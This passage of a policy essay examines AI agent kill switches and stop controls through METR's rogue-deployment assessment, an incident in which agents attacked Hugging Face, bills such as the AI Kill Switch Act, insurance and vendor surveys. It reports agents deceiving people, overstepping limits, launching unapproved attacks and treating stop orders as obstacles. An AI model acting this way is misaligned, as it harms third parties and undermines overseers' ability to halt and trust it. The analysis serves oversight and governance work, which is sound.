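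The owner of an agent should take the same precautions under either explanation. An agent that ignores a stop order because it misread its priorities does as much damage as one that ignores it for any other reason. The owner should tell the agent plainly that a stop order comes first, and use a switch that works even if the agent disregards that instruction.

### How long the present advantage lasts

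The ordinary argument assumes that people can usually stop a failing agent if they try. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined that assumption at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. It assessed the potential for a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission.

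METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. It also found agents noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering.

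This is probably the best evidence for the ordinary argument's unstated assumption, but METR expected it to go out of date, predicting that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came close to fitting the description. OpenAI had started all their runs, so they weren't strictly a rogue deployment. But the group was large, at about 1,200 agents, and nobody had approved the message board or the attack. They went on for days because nobody was looking for them, and when OpenAI ordered a stop, they didn't prevent it. The agent that reached the internet in September also stopped when a person ended its run.

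Both cases are consistent with METR's judgement that a determined effort would succeed, and Control Room has probably made such an effort quicker since November. But neither case tested that judgement properly, because there is no sign that the agents were trying to survive a shutdown. METR's conclusion also describes models from early 2026, so anyone who cites it in favour of ordinary controls should give the date.

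If a later assessment found that agents could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, companies would need another way to make them stop. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternative training methods in reserve for that situation, such as Thornley's shutdown-neutral agents. Such a method could take years to develop, so someone would have to start funding it well before it was needed. A company that counts only its past losses has no reason to do that.

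## Putting the case to regulators

A law can require a company to build a stop control that its past losses wouldn't justify. Whether it does depends largely on the harms the law addresses, since those harms determine which companies it covers and often when someone must use the control. Some laws and bills address ordinary harms, such as an unfair credit decision. Others address deaths, very large losses or AI that escapes control.

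A hypothetical case shows the difference. A lender with customers in Germany and California uses an AI agent, built on a leading company's model, to review credit-card accounts at night. After a software update, the agent mistakes monthly incomes for annual ones and concludes that many customers can't repay. It wrongly closes 5,000 accounts between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. Cards stop working and bills go unpaid, at an average cost of $200 per customer, or $1 million in total.

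### Texts that start from ordinary harm

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. This duty is meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, so it covers a lender's agent as well as a dangerous machine.

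The Act also covers what happens after a fault. Under Article 20, a maker with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 72 requires makers to monitor their systems in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Article 26 requires the business using the system to suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

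None of this helps the lender's customers yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. On that timetable, no lender's supplier will have to follow the "stop" button rule until more than three years after the EU adopted it.

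In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act mostly covers routine management of AI agents, although its name suggests a bill about AI takeover. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says the standards would explain how to keep an inventory of agents, detect any that exceed their approved limits, and revoke an agent's access at any time. An organisation could use them without expecting a disaster or any particular amount of damage.

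However, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and NIST would have a year after enactment to write them. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and would presumably gain customers.

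### Texts that start from catastrophe

California's SB 1047 was the first prominent attempt to require an off switch for the largest models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage.

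Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or made critical decisions. His objection is close to the ordinary argument for shutdown research, which does not depend on catastrophe. A small model that decides who keeps a bank account can do more everyday harm than a large one that drafts birthday cards, but the bill would have regulated only the large one.

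A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026 and contains no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

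The commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are still in effect, but they are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. The first sixteen companies to sign promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below limits they would set themselves. The promise covers when to hold a model back, not how quickly anyone could halt one, although reporters often described it as agreeing to a kill switch.

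The most detailed American proposal is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers a company that sells access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days to write rules requiring each such company to be able to:

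- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off users;
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use;
- shut the whole system down.

The bill also tells DHS to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", and DHS could order it to take any of the four actions in response.

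News reports and the sponsors' publicity make the bill sound narrower than it is. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a power that DHS could use when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But only one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident requires any damage. That kind is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million. The others are interference with a lawful order to shut down, concealment from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

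Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler, at least as he described it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him as saying anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Kennedy justified the bill with a worst case in which AI improves itself until people can't control it.

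On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill would also require audits of AI developers.

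All of these federal proposals are still bills in December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Any bill that both chambers haven't passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

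### The 5,000 closed accounts

The table applies each text to the lender as if it were in force.

| Measure | Who must be able to stop the agent | Duty to stop or report in this case |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The agent's maker must build in the means, and the lender must oversee the agent | Probably a duty to suspend it, possibly a duty to report |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The lender, if it is a federal contractor | None in the sponsor's account |
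| SB 1047 | The model's developer | None |
| SB 53 | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The model's developer | A duty to report only if the agent pursued an unintended goal |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The model's developer | None in Kennedy's account |
| Frontier Act | Nobody, until the commerce secretary orders it | None |

The losses are far below the damage thresholds. The 5,000 customers would have to lose an average of $20,000 each to reach the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million, $100,000 each to reach SB 1047's, and more than $200,000 each to exceed SB 53's. At $200 per customer, the agent would have to close 500,000 accounts to reach even the lowest threshold.

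The EU's text covers the case because the agent judges whether people can repay, which is a high-risk use whatever the size of the model or the company. But the same law exempts AI that detects financial fraud. If the agent had closed the same 5,000 accounts because it mistook ordinary spending for fraud, the lender might have had no duty under Article 14, although the customers would have been just as badly off.

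The duty to report is less certain than the duty to stop. A serious incident under the Act means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If most of the customers belonged to one ethnic group, the maker would probably have to report discrimination. If the errors fell at random, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether using wrong income figures breached data-protection law. If the lender had built the agent itself on a rented model, it would also be the maker and have both sets of duties.

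Whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers the incident depends on why the agent went wrong. An agent that misreads incomes is still pursuing the lender's goal, so the Act wouldn't apply. But suppose the lender had told the agent to get a person's approval before closing more than 50 accounts a night, and the agent ignored that instruction to get through its list faster. The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that disobeys instructions in "another high-stakes context", a phrase the bill doesn't define. If consumer credit counts, the model's developer would have to report the incident, and DHS could order the developer to suspend the lender's access.

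The customers have lost $1 million whether the agent ignored a limit or misread a number, so an advocate who cares about the loss will find this distinction odd. It makes more sense to someone worried about takeover, because ignoring a limit is stronger evidence of future risk.

As written, and as their sponsors describe them, none of these measures would make the lender reopen the accounts or compensate anybody. Article 20 comes closest, but it requires the maker to correct the system, not its past decisions. Customers would have to seek those remedies under other laws. In the United States, for example, existing credit rules generally require a lender to notify a customer within 30 days of closing an account for a reason like this one, and the customer can then complain.

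### Would the July attack have counted?

Several sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for their bills, but the AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to it. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that carried out the attack were taking a security test. A lawyer could reply that breaking into another company's servers isn't part of a test, but the text doesn't settle this. Another reason the bill might not have applied is that it covers systems that a company makes available to customers, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

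The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement, so the sponsors could hardly have written it with the attack in mind. They could fix the draft fairly easily by ending the exclusion once a system affects anyone outside the test, and by covering models a company uses only internally.

The EU's high-risk rules have a similar gap because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though its separate rules for the makers of the most powerful models might have applied. Changing the stated harm from catastrophe to everyday damage would therefore not have been enough to bring the July attack under the law.

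### Choosing the wording

An advocate who wants the 5,000 accounts protected should ask for ordinary wording. Ordinary wording can cover any lender, hospital or shop whose agent makes decisions that matter, while the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies with a very expensive model and very large sales. It could also improve practice at many organisations. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

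A regulator can also test compliance now if the rule is worded around ordinary errors. An examiner could put the income error into a test copy of the lender's agent and time how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and halt the agent. A similar test of whether the lender could contain an AI takeover would be much less informative, because nobody knows how an agent attempting one would behave.

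However, breadth invites political opposition. When Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He was attacking an open-ended duty, and a badly drafted ordinary law would be open to the same objection. It could also make a small shop buy controls that cost more than the refunds they prevent.

Regulators could require a tested stop control when an agent can affect a set number of people before a person checks its work. If that number were 1,000, the lender would need a control because its agent reaches that many people in an hour. The refund shop's agent made 400 mistakes in a night, so its owner could decide whether a control was worth the money. A doctor who approves each prescription would also fall outside the rule. The right number would vary by industry and should be far lower for a hospital than for a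 shop.

Warnings of catastrophe get more attention. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* notes that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The closure of 5,000 accounts would be very unlikely to bring several bills to Congress in one autumn. But that attention depends on whether officials believe in the danger. WLRN reports that in September President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and a president who thinks so has little reason to sign a bill based on it. He could recognize the lender's losses without believing that claim.

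The emergency powers are the better reason to choose catastrophe wording. European authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a risky system, but the Act gives the company up to 15 working days to comply, whereas DHS could order an immediate halt. If a developer refused to stop a model that was attacking hospitals, a rule requiring it to test the off switch every six months would not help unless someone could force the developer to use the switch.

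DHS might never use the power. A threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage excludes nearly every failure companies have had so far, and a fast failure may be over before the government can respond. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, the damage would pass $100 million after ten minutes, and DHS would still have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order. Such an order is better suited to a failure that lasts for days, as the July attack did.

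Advocates can reduce this problem by choosing triggers that don't require damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, counts interference with a shutdown order as an incident in itself. If a model disabled its off switch but harmed nobody, its operators would still have a clear warning. People who fear takeover should care more about the interference clause than about the $100 million.

### Compliance on paper

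Either kind of law can produce controls that do little in practice, as the trading rule did at Knight. Under Article 14, for example, a lender could have a working "stop" button and still close 5,000 accounts overnight, with nobody awake to press it.

A better rule would limit the time between the start of a fault and the agent halting. The lender's agent closed 1,000 accounts an hour, so a limit of 15 minutes would have kept the closures to about 250. The lender could meet that limit with a monitor, a cap on closures or a night shift, whichever was cheapest. The lender would also have to show the result of a drill with a planted fault, which is much harder to fake than a policy document.

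The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker on this point. It would require a company to "maintain a technical capability" to stop its model, but not to rehearse using it. DHS would have general powers to investigate, but would be required to verify a shutdown only if it had ordered one. The bill also excuses a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed in an emergency might argue that it had only just discovered the defect and had 30 days to fix it.

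Reports to DHS would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. That might encourage companies to report honestly, and it would keep details of weak controls from attackers. But outsiders would learn very little about how often the switches failed unless DHS published counts and delays without naming anyone.

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle but dislikes the term "kill switch". He told Computer Weekly that what matters is whether people can stop a system from causing harm, "regardless of whether it's on or off". For the lender, that would mean checking whether closures were still going through after the agent halted.

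### Who holds the switch

The objection to government control is that an official could switch off a service for bad reasons or by mistake. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* points out that the bill could give Washington significant new power over the country's largest AI companies. The bill contains some protections. An order must be proportionate to the incident, DHS must explain it to Congress, and the company can ask DHS to reconsider and go to a federal appeals court.

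The order stays in force while DHS reconsiders it. The department has five days to answer the company's request, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. The bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it would almost certainly obey first and contest the order afterwards. That is reasonable if the model is attacking hospitals, but much less so if an official has decided that a chatbot's political answers are a "high-stakes context". A precise list of contexts, and a rule that orders expire after a few days unless a court renews them, would remove much of this danger without slowing a real emergency stop.

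Leaving the decision to the company, as Kennedy would, avoids this problem but relies on the company to act against its own interests. In July, OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any point, but another company, Hugging Face, suffered while nobody did so.

A shutdown disrupts other businesses, whoever orders it. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that workflows could break overnight if a model became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model. If the developer withdrew the lender's model to stop the wrong closures, for example, every other business using that model would lose it too. DHS would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. In this case, suspending only the lender's account with the developer would avoid most of the disruption.

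The AI Kill Switch Act asks a company to stop only its own system, which OpenAI already does for its research models in 35 seconds. Some security specialists doubt that a switch is possible. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared it to shutting down the internet globally, and Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that people would have to find AI on phones, laptops and networks before they could turn it off. They are right about a single switch for all AI, which the Act doesn't require, and about models that anyone can download, since a developer can't halt copies on other people's computers.

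The two kinds of wording could go in separate laws. Financial regulators could require tested stop controls for agents that close accounts, much as the EU already does for trading programs. A separate statute could give the government a narrow emergency power over the largest models. An advocate would then have to win two arguments instead of one, but a senator who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy could vote for the stop controls without accepting the case for the emergency power.

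## Putting the case to companies and AI ethics researchers

A company can install stop controls and rehearse using them years before a law requires it to. Its managers don't need to believe in AI takeover to see why this is worth doing, and neither do AI ethics researchers, who study how AI systems affect people's rights and livelihoods. An argument that doesn't depend on catastrophe should therefore suit both groups, but managers worry that stop controls will interrupt useful work, and ethics researchers worry that talk of an off switch lets companies avoid blame.

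### What companies want

A stop control can cause downtime as well as prevent it. In the Finnish ETN article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point warns that people may start bypassing safeguards that interrupt their work too readily. It suggests steering agents instead, using software that compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to offer a safe alternative. In Check Point's experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without safeguards. The company ran these tests itself, as research rather than product trials, but they address the objection a manager is most likely to raise, that safeguards interrupt work.

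Managers may also fear losing a model they depend on. After Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July, Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* (2026) advised companies to make sure their business processes could keep running if the government forced a supplier offline. Advocates who want a company to support off switches should help it plan for a shutdown.

Liability gives managers a reason to act before anything goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio says that courts and regulators consistently hold the organisation that switched on an agent responsible, not the vendor. Nandakumara thinks the business leader who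 approved the agent should answer for its results, and the head of security for how quickly someone can stop it.

Customer trust is harder to measure. A supplier that shows its customers the results of a shutdown drill gives them something they can check, which a promise to use AI responsibly does not. Trust also matters inside the company. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors and malfunctions. Those leaders may see a tested stop control as a way to use agents for more work.

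### What an insurer would ask

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that neither mention AI agents nor charge for the risk. Insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from such policies, so a company that assumes it is covered may find at renewal that it isn't. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger insurance market. The other contributors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.

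An insurer that offered explicit cover would want to know much of what a good shutdown drill reveals. The paper's suggested questions include:

- What evidence does the company have that it can return a system to an earlier version?
- What can each agent access, how fast can it act, and what takes over if it fails?
- Does the company have an incident response plan, and does it record near misses?
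- How often do people override the agent?
- Who is in charge of AI risk, what powers do they have, and can they explain the main safeguards?

Policyholders often answer questionnaires incorrectly, sometimes on purpose, so Trout and colleagues also want regular technical tests. In one, called "chaos testing", testers introduce a fault, such as false data from one agent, and check whether the rest of the system keeps it from spreading.

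They also want insurers to help during an incident. A company with cyber insurance can call a hotline at any hour, and the insurer sends lawyers and investigators it has already approved. An AI insurer would need technicians who could find the failing agent, isolate it or return it to a safe state, and repair the fault before the damage grew. Few such teams exist yet. Afterwards, investigators would use the logs to reconstruct events and ask whether managers had ignored warnings. An insurer investigating OpenAI's July incident would presumably have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

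Insurance can weaken a company's reason to buy controls unless having them lowers the premium. The large retailer with the faulty refund agent expects to lose $200,000 a year without controls and $16,800 with them. In a simplified version of the paper's pricing formula, the premium is the expected loss divided by one minus the insurer's profit margin. If that margin is 20% and the insurer pays every loss in full, the retailer's premium without controls is $250,000.

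Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A discount that size would save the retailer $62,500, but false stops would cost it $36,000, so it would have reason to spend only $26,500 a year on the controls, compared with $147,200 if it had no insurance. If the insurer trusted the controls enough to price them fully, the premium would fall to $21,000 and the retailer would have more reason to install them than an uninsured company. Good evidence from drills is therefore worth money to both the retailer and the insurer.

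Some losses would remain uninsured. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such losses for now, including those from a supplier's outage. If a supplier withdrew a model and a shop's agent stopped working, the shop might receive no payout, so it would still need a fallback. It would also need detailed logs to show whether a wrong refund came from the model or from the shop's own settings.

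### How many companies can stop an agent

Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK, and only 6% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. But in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives in six countries, 26% said they could do it within minutes.

Other surveys measured different abilities. Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* (2026) counts companies with a single control that ends an agent's access to every system. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey by Salt Labs on automatic stops, and PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on automatic blocking. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says that the security company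 Token financed its survey and helped write the questions.

| Sponsor and what it sells | People surveyed | What they said they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, agent management | 900 | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |
| Okta, identity tools for agents | 306 | 26% can revoke an agent's access within minutes |
| Kiteworks, data security | 459 | 21% have one control that ends an agent's access everywhere |
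| Salt Security, agent security | More than 380 | 17.5% can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly |
| Token Security, agent security | 418 | 11% automatically block an agent that steps outside its job |

Every sponsor sells a remedy for the problem it measured, so each benefits from a low figure. But respondents may overstate their abilities. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey for the security company Cequence in which 94% of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. These biases would shift the figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

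Revoking an agent's access may not stop it either. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a survey for the security company Delinea, notes that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the agent's session, so the agent may keep working in the meantime.

An advocate who quotes the 6% should name Gravitee, say what it sells and mention Okta's higher figure. Asking the company to plant a fault and time its own staff's response would be more persuasive. In Gravitee's survey, 58% of respondents had already needed to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, which means many managers can also look up how long it took last time.

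### Kill switches for sale

Several companies now sell kill switches for AI agents, and some have used the July attack to advertise them. JetStream cited the attack within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), and Straiker cited it on 4 August in *As AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026). This advertising makes managers aware of the problem, but it also makes anyone who raises the subject sound like a salesperson.

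The products do very different things. Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Cybernews reports that CrowdStrike's product stops an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Okta's kill switch never acts automatically, and an administrator has to disable the agent in three places.

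ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that sets a limit on how often an event, such as a new customer message, can trigger an agent. By default it only sends warning emails, though customers can set it to disable the trigger after three consecutive days above the limit. This is a sensible way to control costs, but even if the fault exceeded the limit, the small shop's refund agent would lose about £86,000 in those three days.

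A manager who has bought something called a kill switch may reasonably think the problem is solved. An advocate can avoid this by dropping the term and asking how long it takes from the start of a fault until the agent, its scripts and its copies have all stopped. The advocate can use the same measurement to answer a sceptic who says the market has already done the research. If independent testers found that the available products stopped everything quickly, the case for more research on stopping agents would be much weaker.

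### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

AI ethics researchers have a longer-running dispute with people who fear AI takeover. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

The complaint combines several claims that need separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version, in which talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and also increased the fear of extinction. It questions whether more investment necessarily distracts anyone, but accepts that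 technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

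This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both at once. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Because grant budgets are limited, a funder who moves 10 of 100 units from studying unfair credit decisions to studying takeover has 10 fewer for credit decisions, even if everyone remains just as worried about them. The same paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Records of grants and committee hearings would test that claim better than another experiment on readers.

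*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) questions the idea that safety research is mainly about extinction. It reviews mostly peer-reviewed research and finds much practical work on current systems, such as making them harder to fool and explaining how they reach their answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that tying the whole field to extinction may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general.

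The review supports presenting shutdown research as ordinary engineering. But it covers mostly peer-reviewed work, so it probably undercounts writing about takeover, much of which appears on company websites and online forums. A paper's subject also doesn't show why its authors wrote it, since someone who fears takeover and someone who wants fewer mistaken refunds might both study monitors.

### Chowdhury's objection

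Rumman Chowdhury's objection applies even when the case for shutdown research doesn't mention extinction. In Zee News, she argues that treating the July attack as a reason for a big off switch lets the industry ignore a deeper fault in how it sets up agents, which is that companies give them "tools and credentials they do not need". Focusing on an off switch draws attention to the moment of failure, when the company can appear as the rescuer, and away from the same company's earlier decision to give the agent so much access.

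Surveys support her description. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), commissioned by the security company Aembit, found that nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a 1Password survey in which agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they had not been approved to access. Illumio's Nandakumara says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". These figures also come from vendors, but PocketOS did lose its database through an unrestricted token.

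Chowdhury wants independent testing and "effective shutdown capabilities", and she warns that agents trained to complete goals may treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle. Her warning is close to the reasoning in the coffee example, but she calls the behavior a design and training problem rather than a rebellion. Her view gives people who reject the takeover argument a reason to support research on how training affects an agent's response to a stop order.

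To meet her objection, an advocate should start with access. The company should justify each permission before it deploys an agent, and investigators should ask why the agent had a credential before asking how fast anyone could have revoked it. The stop control then addresses the harm an agent can do with the access it needs, as GPT-4o did through conversation alone.

The ordinary case also needs to cover who may demand a stop. So far the owner has usually decided, although other people often notice the harm first. Suppose a council uses an agent to review welfare benefits, and a fault makes it wrongly stop 100 people's payments an hour. Over an eight-hour day, 800 people would lose their money. If one in twenty phones the council at once, it will have ten complaints after two hours. A rule that ten similar complaints pause the agent's power to stop payments would limit the harm to about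 200 people. False complaints would do little damage, because payments would continue while staff checked.

Restoring the payments would not cover a late fee on someone's rent, so the council should also decide in advance whom it will compensate. Liability insurance may pay a person who sues, but few people would sue over a £50 fee. If the council promised £50 to everyone affected, each hour of the fault would cost it £5,000, and it would then count the claimants' losses when calculating what a faster stop is worth.

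Stop controls still can't fix an unfair system that works as its owner intended. If the council had told the agent to cut off payments on weak evidence, no monitor would report a fault. Complaints might trigger a pause, but the council could restart the agent the next day with the same instructions. Such systems need appeals, audits and sometimes bans, and an advocate shouldn't tell the ethics researchers who work on them that shutdown research can replace those remedies.

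### What an advocate should disclose

Suppose an advocate thinks AI takeover is fairly likely and has an hour to persuade the retailer's board to buy a monitor and an off switch. The figures for wrong refunds are sound. The advocate could argue from both wrong refunds and takeover, argue only from wrong refunds but disclose the belief about takeover, or argue only from wrong refunds and not mention that belief.

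Presenting both everyday losses and catastrophes gives the board the most information, and it is the right choice when the request depends on both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* does this for insurers. Most of it concerns everyday losses, which the authors think private insurers can cover. A separate part, on catastrophes, proposes that AI companies insure each other and that governments cover the largest losses, but concedes that nobody can insure against extinction. The drawback is that a board deciding about refunds may spend its time arguing about extinction, and may suspect that the refund figures are a pretext.

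The advocate could disclose other concerns in one or two sentences, such as "I also worry about AI takeover, but none of these figures depends on it." Homeland Security News Wire similarly notes that researchers' predictions of a loss of control are contested, then argues for stop tests anyway.

An advocate who fears AI takeover isn't necessarily dishonest to leave that out, just as an engineer can explain a fire alarm without listing the fears that led them to fire safety. But the omission misleads when the fear affects the recommendation. If the advocate cites refund losses to ask the retailer to fund training that makes future agents neutral about shutdown, but the real reason is fear of takeover, the board can't tell that this reason is missing. The omission also misleads if the advocate chose the highest plausible failure rate because a disaster seemed likely anyway. A useful test is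 whether the advocate would still recommend the same purchase if convinced that takeover was impossible.

Advocates making this case should, by default, disclose what they think about AI takeover. Readers treat Gravitee's 6% with caution because they know what Gravitee sells, and a board should be able to treat an advocate's figures the same way. Advocates who have written about takeover publicly also take a risk if they hide their views, because a board member can easily find the article. Ethics researchers would probably react worse, since many already suspect that ordinary language can hide another agenda. Someone who thinks takeover is a fantasy but mentions it to get attention should disclose that too.

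A reasonable objection is that leading with ordinary failures is outdated, because the summer of 2026 made catastrophe easier to believe in. Members of Congress introduced several bills based on the risk of catastrophe. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the July agents' message boards as AI "civilizations", critics said the comparison distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. A writer in Fortune (2026) agreed about OpenAI's responsibility but argued that far more people should be extremely concerned, and that the comparison helped non-experts understand the attack.

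This shows that catastrophe gets attention, but not that it persuades more people than before. Polls that asked the same people the same questions before and after July would be much better evidence. Gravitee's surveys come closest for companies. Between its April and November reports, the share of leaders who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, while the share of agents that companies monitored and secured only rose from 56% to 57%. The surveys didn't ask about takeover, and other events may explain the change. Still, whatever made these leaders feel less prepared had not yet led them to monitor and secure many more of their agents.
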